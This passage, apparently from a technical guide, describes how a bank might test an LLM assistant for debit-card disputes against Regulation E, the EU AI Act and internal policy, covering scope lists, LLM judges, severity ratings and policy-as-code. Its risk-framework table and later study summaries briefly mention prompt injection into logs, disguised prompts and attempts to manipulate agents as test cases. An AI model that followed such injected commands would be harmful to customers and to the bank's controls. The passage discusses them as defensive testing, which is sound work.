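Severity also depends on who reads the output. Ding and colleagues describe a deliberately selective email that briefs cancer doctors each morning on the day's patients. They also warn about messages to patients that unintentionally play down serious symptoms. If both kinds of message left out which symptoms need urgent care, the omission would be trivial for the doctor, who already knows them. A patient who doesn't know them might stay at home with one.

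### Permitted, redirected and refused requests

The specialist's answers also help the team define the assistant's scope. The assistant handles permitted requests itself, redirects legitimate requests that need someone else, and refuses requests it should not help with at all.

| Scope | Customer's request | Assistant's response |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Describes a debit-card payment she didn't make, a wrong amount or a double charge | Offers to open a case |
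| Permitted | Asks how long she has to report a payment | Gives the deadline and the date it runs from |
| Redirected | Says that her card is stolen | Connects her at once to staff who can block it |
| Redirected | Disputes a credit-card payment | Sends her to the credit-card team |
| Redirected | Disputes a payment on a dead parent's account | Passes the conversation to a specialist |
| Refused | Wants to see payments on a neighbor's account | Declines |
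| Refused | Asks how to word a false claim | Declines |

Each entry should describe what the customer means rather than the words she uses, since she may never say "dispute." Every redirection also needs a destination that works, including at night, because sending a customer with a stolen card to a closed office amounts to refusing her.

*Persona Guardrail*, which describes a system built at Uber, compares several ways of specifying scope to an LLM judge. The test messages were for four kinds of assistant, including one for banking.

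| What the judge received | Out-of-scope requests caught | Legitimate messages wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| List of permitted requests | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Permitted list, revised after errors | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| List of blocked requests only | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Revised permitted list plus blocked list | 96.8% | 8.2% |

A list of blocked requests did badly on its own because nobody can list everything an assistant isn't for. The comparison somewhat favors permitted lists, since the researchers labeled the test messages using the same lists they gave the judge. Even so, the gap between 93.5% and 14.5% is large enough that the bank should start with a list of permitted requests. The bank can first run the check without blocking anything, which is how Uber finds legitimate requests that a list has missed.

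The bank should not copy how the Uber system handles messages that combine a permitted request with a forbidden one. Its judge blocked 92% of them. Blocking is sensible when the forbidden request is an attack, but a customer might write, "I never bought this, should I sue them?" The assistant should offer to open a dispute case and say that it can't advise on suing. Blocking the whole message would produce another missed dispute.

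### How experts rate errors

Medicine has the most careful recent work on rating the severity of these errors. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. It lists 4,249 actions that a doctor might plausibly take in these cases. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Actions rated 4 to 6 are uncertain, so neither taking nor omitting them counts as an error.

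Following the advice of 20 general models and four clinical tools could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The true share may be lower, because the automatic grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any system's advice.

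The bank could have three dispute specialists use the same scale. For "I never bought this," they might give "offer to open a case" a 9, "explain how store refunds work" a 5, and "tell her she must contact the store first" a 1. The reply about returns then contains nothing rated below 5, and the error is severe only because the reply omits the offer to open a case. A reviewer who rates only the sentences in the reply will miss that omission.

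Wu and colleagues rated an error severe only if all three physicians did, and otherwise lowered the rating by one level. This reduces noise in a benchmark. At the bank, however, if only one specialist rates an error severe, that specialist may have seen what happened to a customer who missed the deadline, so the team should ask for the reason before lowering the rating.

LLM judges have particular trouble detecting omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) paired complete clinical notes with versions that contained one error, and measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score. Eight judge designs did so 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, compared with 50% for guessing. Rewording the instructions or having judges vote didn't make them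 useful for detecting omissions.

The software performed better when it first listed the facts from the consultation and then checked the note for each one. Even then, one version found only 25% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the good ones, while another found 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The bank has an easier problem because its specialist has already said what a good answer must include. Its judge can check whether the assistant offered to open a case, rather than whether anything is missing.

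Models also need help to judge how much an omission matters. Without a rubric, two models grading the importance of missing facts agreed barely more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.18). With written definitions of "critical," "supporting" and "peripheral," a pair of models reached 0.66, but this was a different pair grading different facts, so the definitions may not explain the whole improvement. People can apply a detailed list of errors fairly consistently. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), pairs of law students sorted 480 answers about Vietnamese law into nine error categories, with a kappa of 0.72 before they discussed their disagreements.

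Two studies of legal tasks also suggest that the team should test its judge on real conversations. *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with lawyers' scores for 28 models. The correlation was 0.91 on exam answers, where the judge had a reference answer, but 0.31 on arguments about real Chinese court cases. The lawyers scored only ten case prompts per model, so the second figure is rough. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests answers about Korean statutes, the judge agreed with people 88% of the time. But it often passed generic answers that people had marked down for not naming the body involved, such as the Ministry of National Defense. At the bank, a similar judge might approve "please contact the relevant department."

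### A framework for regulated software

A bank that wants to check its own list against a wider one can use the framework that Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes for fields such as healthcare and finance. It sorts risks into six categories and assigns tests for each to three layers of the software:

- The guardrail and policy layer limits what the application accepts and produces. At the bank, it includes the scope check.
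- The prompt orchestration and retrieval layer builds the prompt, finds documents and processes the model's output. A deadline from an expired policy would be a failure here.
- The system and user experience layer determines when the assistant runs, what the user sees and what the software logs. The screen on which a customer confirms a payment belongs to it.

Zhou illustrates the categories with an assistant inside a clinical research platform that answers staff questions about using the product and must not comment on patients' treatment. The table is a condensed version of Zhou's and includes Zhou's ratings of how far a team can automate the tests.

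| Risk category | Example in the research assistant | Main tests | Main layers | Potential for automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Mixes old and current workflows, or skips a step | Questions with expert answers; comparison with sources | Orchestration and retrieval; system logs | High for patterns and fixed constraints; experts review new subjects |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Gives clinical commentary | Prompts that should lead to refusal or redirection | Guardrail; whole system | High for refusals and keywords; medium for nuanced content |
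| Privacy and security | Repeats an identifier it should hide | Planted fake identifiers; prompt injection; log audits | Guardrail; orchestration; system logs | High for identifiers and injection; experts review edge cases |
| Bias and unfairness | Gives large academic centers fuller guidance than small community sites | Paired prompts; comparison of groups | Orchestration; user experience and analytics | Medium for measurements; experts must interpret them |
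| Instability under change | Refuses less reliably after a model update | Fixed regression suite; monitoring of trends | Orchestration; monitoring and deployment | High for tests and alerts; experts decide whether to accept a change |
| Adversarial use and misuse | Follows a command injected into a log | Deliberate attacks, which then become regression tests | Guardrail; orchestration; access control | Medium for replaying known attacks; finding new ones stays partly manual |

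The framework combines published research, regulators' guidance and Zhou's experience with an assistant of this kind, and the clinical case illustrates it. The framework sets no thresholds for passing a test. Zhou gives no failure counts for the assistant, doesn't compare the framework with another method, and acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organizations or uses. The automation ratings are therefore one practitioner's informed judgment.

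Some of the "high" ratings also depend on work that people have to do first. Software can easily check whether an answer contains "60 days from the statement date," but only after an expert has listed that as a required fact. A keyword check can confirm that the assistant refused a request, but not that the refusal was appropriate. If the assistant replied to "I never bought this" with a refusal, the check would correctly detect the refusal but not the lost dispute.

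Of the six categories, factual errors and omissions comes closest to covering the missed dispute. Zhou defines it as contradicting an authoritative source or leaving out facts that an expert would consider necessary. The research assistant mainly gives information, so facts are most of what it can leave out. The bank's assistant can also leave out an action, so the bank should add a category for that. Each saved test would then contain a customer's message, the facts the answer must include and the state the case system should be in afterwards.

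### Unequal treatment

Nobody can find the failure in Zhou's example of the academic centers and community sites by reading one answer at a time. A short answer to a small site may be correct and courteous, and look deficient only next to the longer answer that a large center received.

At the bank, customers who write limited English are the obvious group to check, because the CFPB identified them as likely to have particular trouble with chatbots. The dispute specialist could read a hundred of their conversations and find only a few missed disputes, as in any other hundred, and so not notice that the assistant misses theirs more often. An overall score won't reveal the problem either. Suppose the assistant offers a case to 94% of other customers who need one, but to only 85% of those who write limited English. If the latter are 5% of customers, the gap lowers the overall rate by less than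 half a percentage point.

A paired test changes one characteristic of the customer and keeps the request the same. The bank could take 200 disputes and write each in two versions, one in fluent English and one in limited English. Staff who work with these customers should base the second version on real messages, because an engineer's imitation may contain mistakes that no customer makes. Software can then count the cases offered:

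| Result for a pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both versions get an offer | 166 |
| Only the fluent version gets one | 22 |
| Only the limited-English version gets one | 4 |
| Neither gets one | 8 |

The fluent versions get 188 offers and the others 170. In 26 pairs only one version gets an offer, and in 22 of those it is the fluent one. If the wording made no difference, these pairs would split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 2,000 such tests.

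The team should also run a third version of each message, in fluent English with an irrelevant detail added, such as a remark about the weather. Wu and colleagues had specialists choose, for each medical case, ten changes that should not affect the advice, and every model did worse on the changed cases. If the bank's assistant also misses more disputes in the messages with the added detail, part of the gap may come from a general sensitivity to unfamiliar wording. The bank still has to fix that sensitivity, since it would affect customers with limited English more often.

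Counting offers won't detect a difference in tone or in how much the assistant explains, so someone should read a sample of the pairs side by side. Group comparisons can also use experts' labels. To compare error rates between places, *Place Matters* (2025) had two lawyers label models' summaries of the law as accurate, a minor hallucination or a major hallucination. The bank could compare severity ratings between customers in the same way.

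Some differences in treatment are justified. A customer who says a relative has been using her card without permission may need a specialist, but one who says she is 80 shouldn't get a different deadline. The team should agree on which differences are justified before looking at the results, because it is easy to find a reason for almost any difference afterwards.

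## Legal and policy obligations as testable rules

The dispute specialist can decide much of what makes a good answer, but the bank must also meet requirements set by law. Regulators write these in prose that software can't run, so someone first has to turn each obligation into a statement that is true or false of a particular conversation, case record or procedure.

### Splitting an obligation into parts

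The team first finds out which rules apply. A compliance officer can usually work this out from where the customers live, which product they use, what data the assistant handles and what it can do on its own. The bank's customers are US consumers with debit cards, so Regulation E applies. The officer also lists the bank's own promises, such as its dispute policy, because a bank can promise more than the law requires. The officer should also record which rules don't apply and why, since the reason may stop being true. For example, EU law will apply if the bank starts offering accounts in Ireland.

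The officer then splits each obligation into six parts. This is how the duty to investigate looks:

| Part | Question | Duty to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who has to act? | The bank |
| Trigger | What starts the duty? | A customer's notice of an error |
| Duty | What must the actor do? | Investigate promptly and decide whether there was an error |
| Deadline | By when? | 10 business days after the notice |
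| Exception | When does the rule change? | Longer periods for some payments and for new accounts |
| Evidence | What would show that the actor complied? | Time of the customer's message, case record, date of the decision |

The bank conducts the investigation and must finish it on time, but the assistant can cause a breach by failing to recognize the notice that starts the time limit.

Finally, the officer asks where a breach would be visible.

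| Where a breach shows | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| In one output or action | Assistant tells a customer to file a police report before the bank will investigate | Check on each answer |
| Only across many outputs | Assistant often fails to send customers to the phone number that takes disputes | Measurement over many traces |
| Only in the organization's conduct | Bank denies claims without looking at its own records | Audit of case files and procedures |

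The second example comes from the rule that a bank may insist on a particular phone number only if it has reasonable procedures for referring customers there. One missed referral by the assistant doesn't prove that the procedures are unreasonable, but 400 in a month probably would.

Checks on outputs may cover only a small share of obligations. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, used language models to extract rules from parts of the EU AI Act, a US health privacy rule (HIPAA), a US government framework for AI risk and Microsoft's internal AI standard. A model then labeled each rule with the evidence that could be used to test it. Only 45 of the 385 distinct rules, or 12%, could be tested from inputs and outputs. HIPAA supplied 31 of the 45, and the AI Act supplied none. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on the model's labels. It will also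 be higher for laws about how a business treats its customers than for laws about how it manages its software. Even under HIPAA, only 40% of the obligations could be tested from inputs and outputs.

### What Regulation E requires

The regulation's text, as published by the CFPB, allows a notice of error to be oral or written. The notice must let the bank identify the customer and the account, and indicate why the customer believes there is an error. As far as possible, it must also give the error's type, date and amount. Customers don't need to give an account number if the bank can find the account another way, so someone logged in to the app has already met the identification requirement.

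If the bank adds a voice version of the assistant, a spoken complaint will count too. The bank may require written confirmation within 10 business days, but it has to tell the customer this and give her the address when she first complains. It can't wait for the confirmation to start investigating.

The definition of an error covers unauthorized payments, wrong amounts, and a customer's request for information to find out whether an error exists. "What's this $64 charge?" can therefore start the bank's response period even if the customer hasn't alleged an error. The bank can comply with such a request by sending the information before the deadline.

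The customer who wrote, "There's a $64 charge from a store I've never been to. How long do I have to dispute it?" has arguably already given notice, since she identified the payment and explained why it looks wrong. An assistant that only gives her the right deadline may have failed to pass on a valid notice.

A customer normally has to report an error within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement that shows it. The rule "report date ≤ statement date + 60 days" misses an exception. If the customer asks for information about a payment and then reports an error based on the bank's reply, the 60 days run from the date the bank sent that reply. For a statement sent on June 15, the ordinary deadline is August 14. If she asks about the payment on August 1 and the bank sends the details on August 5, she has until October 4. A check that used only the simple rule would reject an answer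 that gave the October date.

The time the bank has to investigate depends on the payment:

| Payment | Decide or credit the account within | If it credits the account, decide within |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary electronic transfer | 10 business days | 45 days |
| Debit-card payment at a point of sale, such as a store's card terminal | 10 business days | 90 days |
| Payment started outside a US state | 10 business days | 90 days |
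| Payment within 30 days after the account's first deposit | 20 business days | 90 days |

Most of the assistant's cases concern debit-card payments at stores, so the 90-day exception usually applies. The exception doesn't extend the first deadline. Suppose the customer reports the $64 payment on Wednesday, July 8, 2026. The bank has until July 22 to decide or to credit her account (counting every weekday as a business day). In some cases of suspected fraud, it may hold back up to $50 of the credit. If it credits her account, it has until October 6 to finish investigating.

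The bank promises 45 days in its own policy, which is lawful because the regulation allows up to 90. However, a check based only on the regulation would pass an answer that told customers 90 days, which contradicts the policy. The inventory should record both numbers, and someone in compliance should confirm that the bank meant to be more generous than the law, because whoever wrote the policy may have missed the exception.

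### A code check, a classifier and a decision for a person

The investigation period suits a code check, because it depends on a few facts that the bank already has on file.

> First deadline = notice + 10 business days, or + 20 for a payment within 30 days after the first deposit
>
> Final deadline, if the bank has credited the account = notice + 45 days, or + 90 for a point-of-sale, foreign or new-account payment

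Software can run this check every morning on all open cases and warn staff two days before a deadline. The check catches a late case whatever the cause, though it isn't a guardrail on the assistant's text. It needs the time of the customer's message, because the case may not reach the system until a day later.

Sorting payments into the right categories is the difficult part, and the official comments supply good test cases. According to CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, the point-of-sale exception covers a cash-only debit-card transaction at a merchant's terminal, but not a withdrawal from an ATM in the merchant's building. Two customers could therefore withdraw $100 in cash at the same supermarket on the same day and have different final deadlines. The comment also covers mail and telephone orders but doesn't mention online orders, so compliance staff have to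 decide how to treat them before an engineer writes the code.

Recognizing a notice is a job for a classifier, because customers can describe an error in endless ways. The official comments help here too, since they draw lines that an engineer would be unlikely to guess. The team can label messages such as these to train and test the classifier:

| Customer's message | Notice of error? | Reason |
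|---|---|---|
| "Did my gym payment go through?" | No | She is only checking whether the bank made a payment |
| "What's this $64 from a gym? I never joined one." | Yes | She is questioning a payment |
| "I lost my card." | Not by itself | She hasn't mentioned possible unauthorized use |
| "I lost my card and someone may have used it." | Yes | She has |
| "Send me a copy of that receipt." | Yes | The bank can't tell why she wants it |
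| "Send me a copy of that receipt for my taxes." | No | She wants it for her records |

As the two receipt requests illustrate, the law requires a bank to treat a request for documents as an error unless it is clear that the customer only wants a duplicate for tax or other records. The team should set the classifier to treat these requests the same way, even though this will increase its false alarms.

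This classifier addresses the CFPB's warning about chatbots that miss disputes. The 2023 report behind the warning describes chatbots and scripts that recognize a dispute only if the customer uses particular words. Language models depend much less on exact wording, but the bank's assistant still missed three disputes in the specialist's six notes. The report imposes no obligations, as the CFPB states in a footnote, but a bank that misses a notice has a problem under Regulation E. The report is mainly useful for showing that the regulator knows about this failure.

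A person should handle late reports of stolen cards. A bank that receives a notice after the 60 days doesn't have to follow the usual investigation procedure, but Sonbuchner warns that some banks wrongly conclude that the customer has also lost all protection against unauthorized payments. In Sonbuchner's example, a customer loses his card on January 1, 2025, and notices the same day. Someone spends $400 on January 2 and $600 on January 6, and the bank sends the statement with both payments on February 5. On April 10 someone spends another $800, and the customer reports the loss on April 30. He is liable for $50 of the first payment, $450 of the second and all of the third, for a total of $1,300. The bank is responsible for the other $500, which he might never claim if an assistant told him he was too late.

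Software could do this arithmetic only after someone has established when the customer learned the card was missing and whether he authorized any of the payments. The bank has the burden of proof for an unauthorized payment. The assistant should collect the facts, say nothing about who will bear the loss, and pass the case to the specialist.

The assistant can also cause problems by being too reassuring. Once a bank notifies a customer that a provisional credit is final, it generally can't take the money back, even if it later learns that the merchant has refunded her. The regulation generally allows banks to give such notices orally or in writing, so a message from the assistant saying "that $64 is yours to keep" might count as one. The application should fill in the status of a credit from the case record instead of letting the model describe it.

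Sonbuchner also lists demands that a bank may not make before it starts investigating, including that the customer contact the merchant first, visit a branch, submit a notarized affidavit or file a police report. An LLM judge can check for these four demands much more reliably than for "any violation of Regulation E."

### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

If the bank offers the assistant to customers in Ireland, it also has to consider the EU AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages. Many older summaries are wrong because lawmakers changed several of the dates in July 2026. The table combines the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

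| Start date | Duties | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Original list of banned practices; AI literacy of staff | Apply, though the literacy duty is now weaker |
| August 2, 2025 | Rules for suppliers of general-purpose models | Apply |
| August 2, 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; other transparency rules | Apply |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content | Apply |
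| December 2, 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including human oversight | Postponed |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed |

The grace period covered systems that were on the market before August 2, 2026. Under the literacy duty, companies used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now they have to take measures that support it.

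The duty most relevant to a chatbot is telling customers that it is one. Article 50, as quoted in ai-act-law.eu's unofficial copy, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, applies to providers of systems that interact directly with people. They must design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. Code can't check whether that exception applies, but the bank can avoid relying on it by putting a permanent notice at the top of the chat screen and having software test that the notice appears. This is also safer than instructing the model to introduce itself as AI, which it might fail to do.

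The officer should record the legal paragraph each rule comes from and read the law itself. A question-and-answer page from the European Commission attributes the chatbot notice to Article 50(2), which covers marking generated content, but the notice is in Article 50(1). A bank that copied this error into its inventory might look up the wrong exceptions and grace period. The Commission's July 2026 guidelines on Article 50 should help with borderline cases.

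The postponed rules include the Act's requirements for human oversight, which apply only to high-risk systems. An assistant that answers questions and opens disputes is probably not one, although a system that decided whether customers could borrow money would be. The bank therefore can't justify its human review by pointing to the AI Act, and it shouldn't drop the review because of the postponement either. Its reasons for having a person look at a late report of a stolen card come from Regulation E. (Whether such oversight works is a separate question.)

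High-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. It is hard to say what counts as a significant change to an LLM application. A team may replace the model twice a year and change nothing else, and a lawyer would have to decide whether that is significant.

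### Liability for a false statement

A company can also be liable for a false statement that breaks no specific rule about chatbots. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the claim over the invented bereavement refund was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue, that the airline made it negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. The tribunal accepted all five points and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

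The chatbot's answer had included a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. A link below a wrong deadline is therefore a poor defense, and the bank has to replace the wrong sentence. The tribunal also found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. An inventory, test results and records of fixes would give a bank at least some evidence of reasonable care, though records of a known problem that nobody fixed could make its position worse.

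The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other Canadian courts, let alone American ones. But its argument doesn't depend on anything unusual about Canada or language models, so the bank would be unwise to assume that a US court would accept the defense the tribunal rejected.

### Turning policy documents into rules automatically

Splitting one regulation into testable rules by hand takes a compliance officer a day or two. A large bank has hundreds of policies, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Of the three methods below, one produces structured records of rules, one produces instructions for an LLM judge, and one produces code that permits or forbids actions.

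**Policy-to-Tests.** Datla and colleagues' system produces a structured record for each rule, which engineers can then turn into guardrails or tests. It works in six steps:

1. Divide the document into paragraphs, keeping the section headings. Single sentences worked less well because they lost qualifiers from the sentences around them.
2. Optionally, keep only the passages that seem to contain obligations, using signs such as "must," "unless" or a time limit.
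3. Have a language model extract the rules in a fixed format. A second model looks for missing or conflicting parts, and another makes small repairs.
4. Merge rules that repeat each other.
5. Label each rule as testable or not, and name the evidence that would test it.
6. For rules that inputs and outputs can test, write sample prompts that should pass and others that try to provoke a violation.

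The format resembles the six-part split above. It has fields for who the rule applies to, the conditions, the exceptions, the requirement, the evidence and the source passage. It has no separate field for a deadline, and the compact version in the paper's appendix also leaves out conditions and exceptions. The bank would have to add all three before using that version for Regulation E.

To test the system, two people independently extracted rules from the same documents, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The system produced at least one rule for 55% to 76% of the passages where people had found any, depending on the document. It did much worse at filling in the fields, where the average similarity between its entries and the human ones was 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini with the judging and repair steps covered 94% of the passages,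 but its similarity score was only 0.56 for requirements and 0.43 for conditions.

The abstract's claim that the rules "closely match strong human baselines" is therefore fair for finding rules but not for writing them down. Some of the mismatch may be due to real ambiguity, since people also disagreed with each other. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule but 0.63 on whom the rule applied to.

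The researchers list typical errors, including dropped qualifiers, nested exceptions, cross-references, and confusion between "may," "should" and "shall." Regulation E has all of these. The 90-day period replaces "45 days under paragraph (c)(2)," but appears in a different paragraph, and a comment explains what counts as a point-of-sale payment. A system that reads one paragraph at a time could easily produce a tidy record with the wrong number of days.

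Datla and colleagues also turned three of the health privacy rules into output guardrails and tested 60 prompts with and without them. A third of the prompts were ordinary, a third disguised their purpose and a third combined several requests. The guardrails reduced the violation rate from 34% to 5%, as judged by an LLM. Most of the reduction came from the disguised prompts, where the rate fell from 58% to 8%. The paper doesn't report how many good answers the guardrails blocked, which matters because blocking every answer would have reduced the violation rate to 0%. The test also covers only three of the 77 rules, so it is stronger evidence that a well-chosen rule can work than that the whole set would work.

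Processing all four documents with this method cost about $20, while the researchers estimate that experienced people need five to eight minutes per rule, or 32 to 51 hours in total. The bank could reasonably use the method for a first draft, as long as the compliance officer reads the regulation as well as the draft.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) turns documents into instructions for an LLM judge without using a structured record. The system reads a product's requirements, design documents and code. A model picks out the sentences that set limits and sorts them into acceptable inputs, unacceptable inputs, acceptable outputs and unacceptable outputs. A second model checks the sorting, and the system attaches examples from the documents. It then writes two prompts, one for judging inputs and one for judging outputs. A security engineer approves each prompt, rejects it or asks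 for changes. In use, the judge returns a verdict with a short reason, and ordinary software allows the message, blocks it or raises an alert.

The researchers tested the method on two internal applications, one for human resources and one for a team that handles security alerts. Security engineers wrote the reference list of rules. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the rules for the human resources application and 19% for the security one. No other model found more than 18% for either. To test enforcement, they used 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application with known correct verdicts. GPT-4o was right 68% to 73% of the time, and the smallest model was right 32% to 42% of the time.

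Accuracy counts missed violations and false alarms together, so the figures don't support Kholkar and Ahuja's claim that this level of accuracy is "highly effective as a first-line defense." Both parts of the test used models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

The engineers deployed both policies after minimal changes, even though the best extraction had missed about half the rules in one application and four-fifths in the other. They may have judged the missing rules unimportant, but a fluent draft may also focus a reviewer's attention on what it contains. A reviewer at the bank should therefore list the main obligations before opening the draft.

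**Translation into Cedar.** The third method produces rules that ordinary software can enforce, written in Cedar, a permissions language that Amazon Web Services released as open source. A Cedar rule might let employees open a file only if they belong to a certain department. A separate program, the policy engine, checks each request against the rules and always gives identical requests the same verdict. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses language models to write such rules from an application's instructions, policy documents and tool definitions.

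Software first builds a schema from the tool definitions, listing the actions and data that a rule may mention. Gemini 3 Pro then drafts the rules. Cedar's own tools check the draft for syntax errors, names that aren't in the schema, rules that contradict each other and rules that can never have an effect. An LLM judge separately compares the draft with the original text. Gemini revises the draft until it passes, and the policy engine then checks every tool call the application makes. The engine doesn't read the conversation, so nothing written there can make it ignore a rule.

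Mondl and colleagues tested this on recorded runs of AI agents that work with medical records. Other researchers had written an 88-rule policy for these agents and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl's team translated the same policy into Cedar, added some narrower rules from the earlier software, and counted the runs that the combined rules would have blocked. These rules would have blocked all 99 runs in which the agent tried to change a record and someone was trying to manipulate the agent.

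It also blocked 253 (98%) of the 259 ordinary runs that tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues interpret these blocks as violations of parts of the policy that nobody had coded before. Many probably are. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to name the patient again and get confirmation before writing to a record, and the recorded agents may never have had anyone to ask. But disconnecting the agents from the record system would have given almost the same results, and the paper doesn't report how many of the blocks were wrong. They acknowledge that developers tend to switch off protections that are too strict.

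Cedar has two further limits at the bank. It evaluates each request without any memory of earlier steps, so the application has to supply any fact about what has already happened, such as whether the customer confirmed the payment. It can also block a tool call, but it can't block a sentence in the assistant's reply or make the assistant call a tool. It can therefore enforce a prohibition such as "never open a case on someone else's account," but it can't prevent a missed dispute, where the assistant fails to call a tool. Much of Regulation E requires a bank to act, so permissions can cover only part of it.

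### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or rule has a certain property. It is stronger than testing because it covers every possible input, including those nobody thought to try. Suppose an engineer at the bank reads that customers have 60 days to report an error and writes this rule in Cedar:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"OpenCase", resource)
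when { context.daysSinceStatement > 60 };
```

The engineer wants to be sure that the assistant can never open a late case. A program called a solver can search for a request that the rules allow even though more than 60 days have passed. In Cedar, a "forbid" rule overrides any rule that permits the same action, so no such request exists. The solver can prove this for every number of days at once. It can also prove that the rule doesn't make another rule pointless. Datla and colleagues offer a similar check, which looks for pairs of rules that require and forbid the same thing.

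The rule is wrong even though the proof is correct. It turns away the customer who asked for information on August 1 and has until October 4. It also prevents the assistant from opening a case for the man with the stolen card, whose bank must still cover $500 of his losses. A check that enforces the rule perfectly makes these mistakes every time, whereas a less reliable one would sometimes let the customers through.

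No solver can find this kind of error from the rule alone, because the regulation isn't part of its input. In Mondl and colleagues' system, only an LLM judge compares the rules with the original text, and its judgment isn't a proof. The solver's proof also depends on the facts it is given. If the application counts from the purchase date instead of the statement date, the engine will correctly apply the rule to the wrong number.

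To find these errors, the bank's compliance officer can write test cases from the regulation without seeing the code. Each case states the facts and the correct legal result, such as "statement sent June 15, information sent August 5, notice received September 20: on time." The engineer then runs the rule on every case. Twenty cases that concentrate on the exceptions will probably find more mistakes than another proof about the main rule. They can't establish that the rule captures the law in full, because the officer may also misread the regulation and some of its phrases have no settled meaning.

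### Whether guardrails are legally sufficient

An IAPP opinion piece by three employees of Luminos.AI, a company that works on the legal risks of AI, calls guardrails legally insufficient. They argue that a guardrail has to run every time someone uses the system, so companies choose cheap, fast methods such as word filters. Legal liability, however, usually depends on context. A chatbot can give misleading financial guidance, disclose one customer's information to another, or treat a protected group worse without using any banned words, so a word filter would miss it.

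The criticism fits general filters, but a guardrail can also test for a specific legal breach, such as making one of the four demands that Regulation E rules out. Cost is also a weaker objection than it used to be, because running a language model as a judge has become much cheaper.

The argument is stronger for breaches that no single output reveals. Even a perfect check on each answer wouldn't show that the assistant misses more disputes from customers who write limited English, or that the bank fails to credit accounts during long investigations. The article recommends broader testing and monitoring of normal use. It also notes that testing a system by deliberately attacking it, a common method, misses most of the problems that ordinary customers run into.

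Recent EU law falls between the two. One of the new bans that took effect on December 2 covers systems that could foreseeably generate non-consensual intimate images, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The law's introductory text lists runtime prompt guardrails as one possible safeguard, along with refusal training, content filters and abuse detection. The safeguards must keep up with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The provider must also correct reported misuse. The bank's assistant has nothing to do with such images, but it is sensible to treat other risks the same way and count a guardrail in a company's favor if the company can show that it works.

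The IAPP article suggests asking the technical team which risks the guardrails don't cover, how consistent the guardrails are, what evidence shows that they work and what happens when they fail. The bank should be able to answer the first question from its inventory if that includes the obligations no guardrail can test, each with an owner. Ordinary compliance work is the safeguard for those obligations. Sonbuchner recommends sampling denied claims to check whether staff reviewed all the relevant records, then looking through long investigations for customers who never received a credit. Banks needed to do both before they had chatbots, but an assistant that opens more cases gives staff more chances to mishandle one.

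## Choosing between automated checks and human review

The bank's team has now looked for failures from the perspectives of the system, the use case and regulation, and its list contains many duplicates. The engineer wrote "no case number after a timeout," the dispute specialist wrote "customer told that her case is open when it isn't," and the compliance officer wrote "no investigation after a valid notice." All three entries could come from the same conversation. The team has to merge such entries, rank the remaining failures, and then decide which ones need a redesign, an automated check or human review.

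### Merging duplicates

When language models list possible failures, a large share of the entries can be duplicates. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) had four models look for failures in the use of a radiotherapy planning system. The models proposed 190 failures. The researchers discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79.

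The bank can merge two entries if they describe the same observable event and the same safeguard would catch both. The engineer's and the specialist's entries meet both conditions, so they become one row, "assistant says a case is open when none exists." The compliance officer's entry describes an effect of both that failure and a missed dispute, so it belongs in the effect column of both rows. The rows stay separate because the two failures need different checks.

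Merged entries often have different severity ratings. An engineer may consider a wrong deadline minor because it takes an hour to fix, while the compliance officer knows that it can make a customer lose her claim. The team should keep the higher rating and the reason for it. Nair and colleagues similarly kept the version of each duplicate with the higher risk score.

### Ranking by severity first

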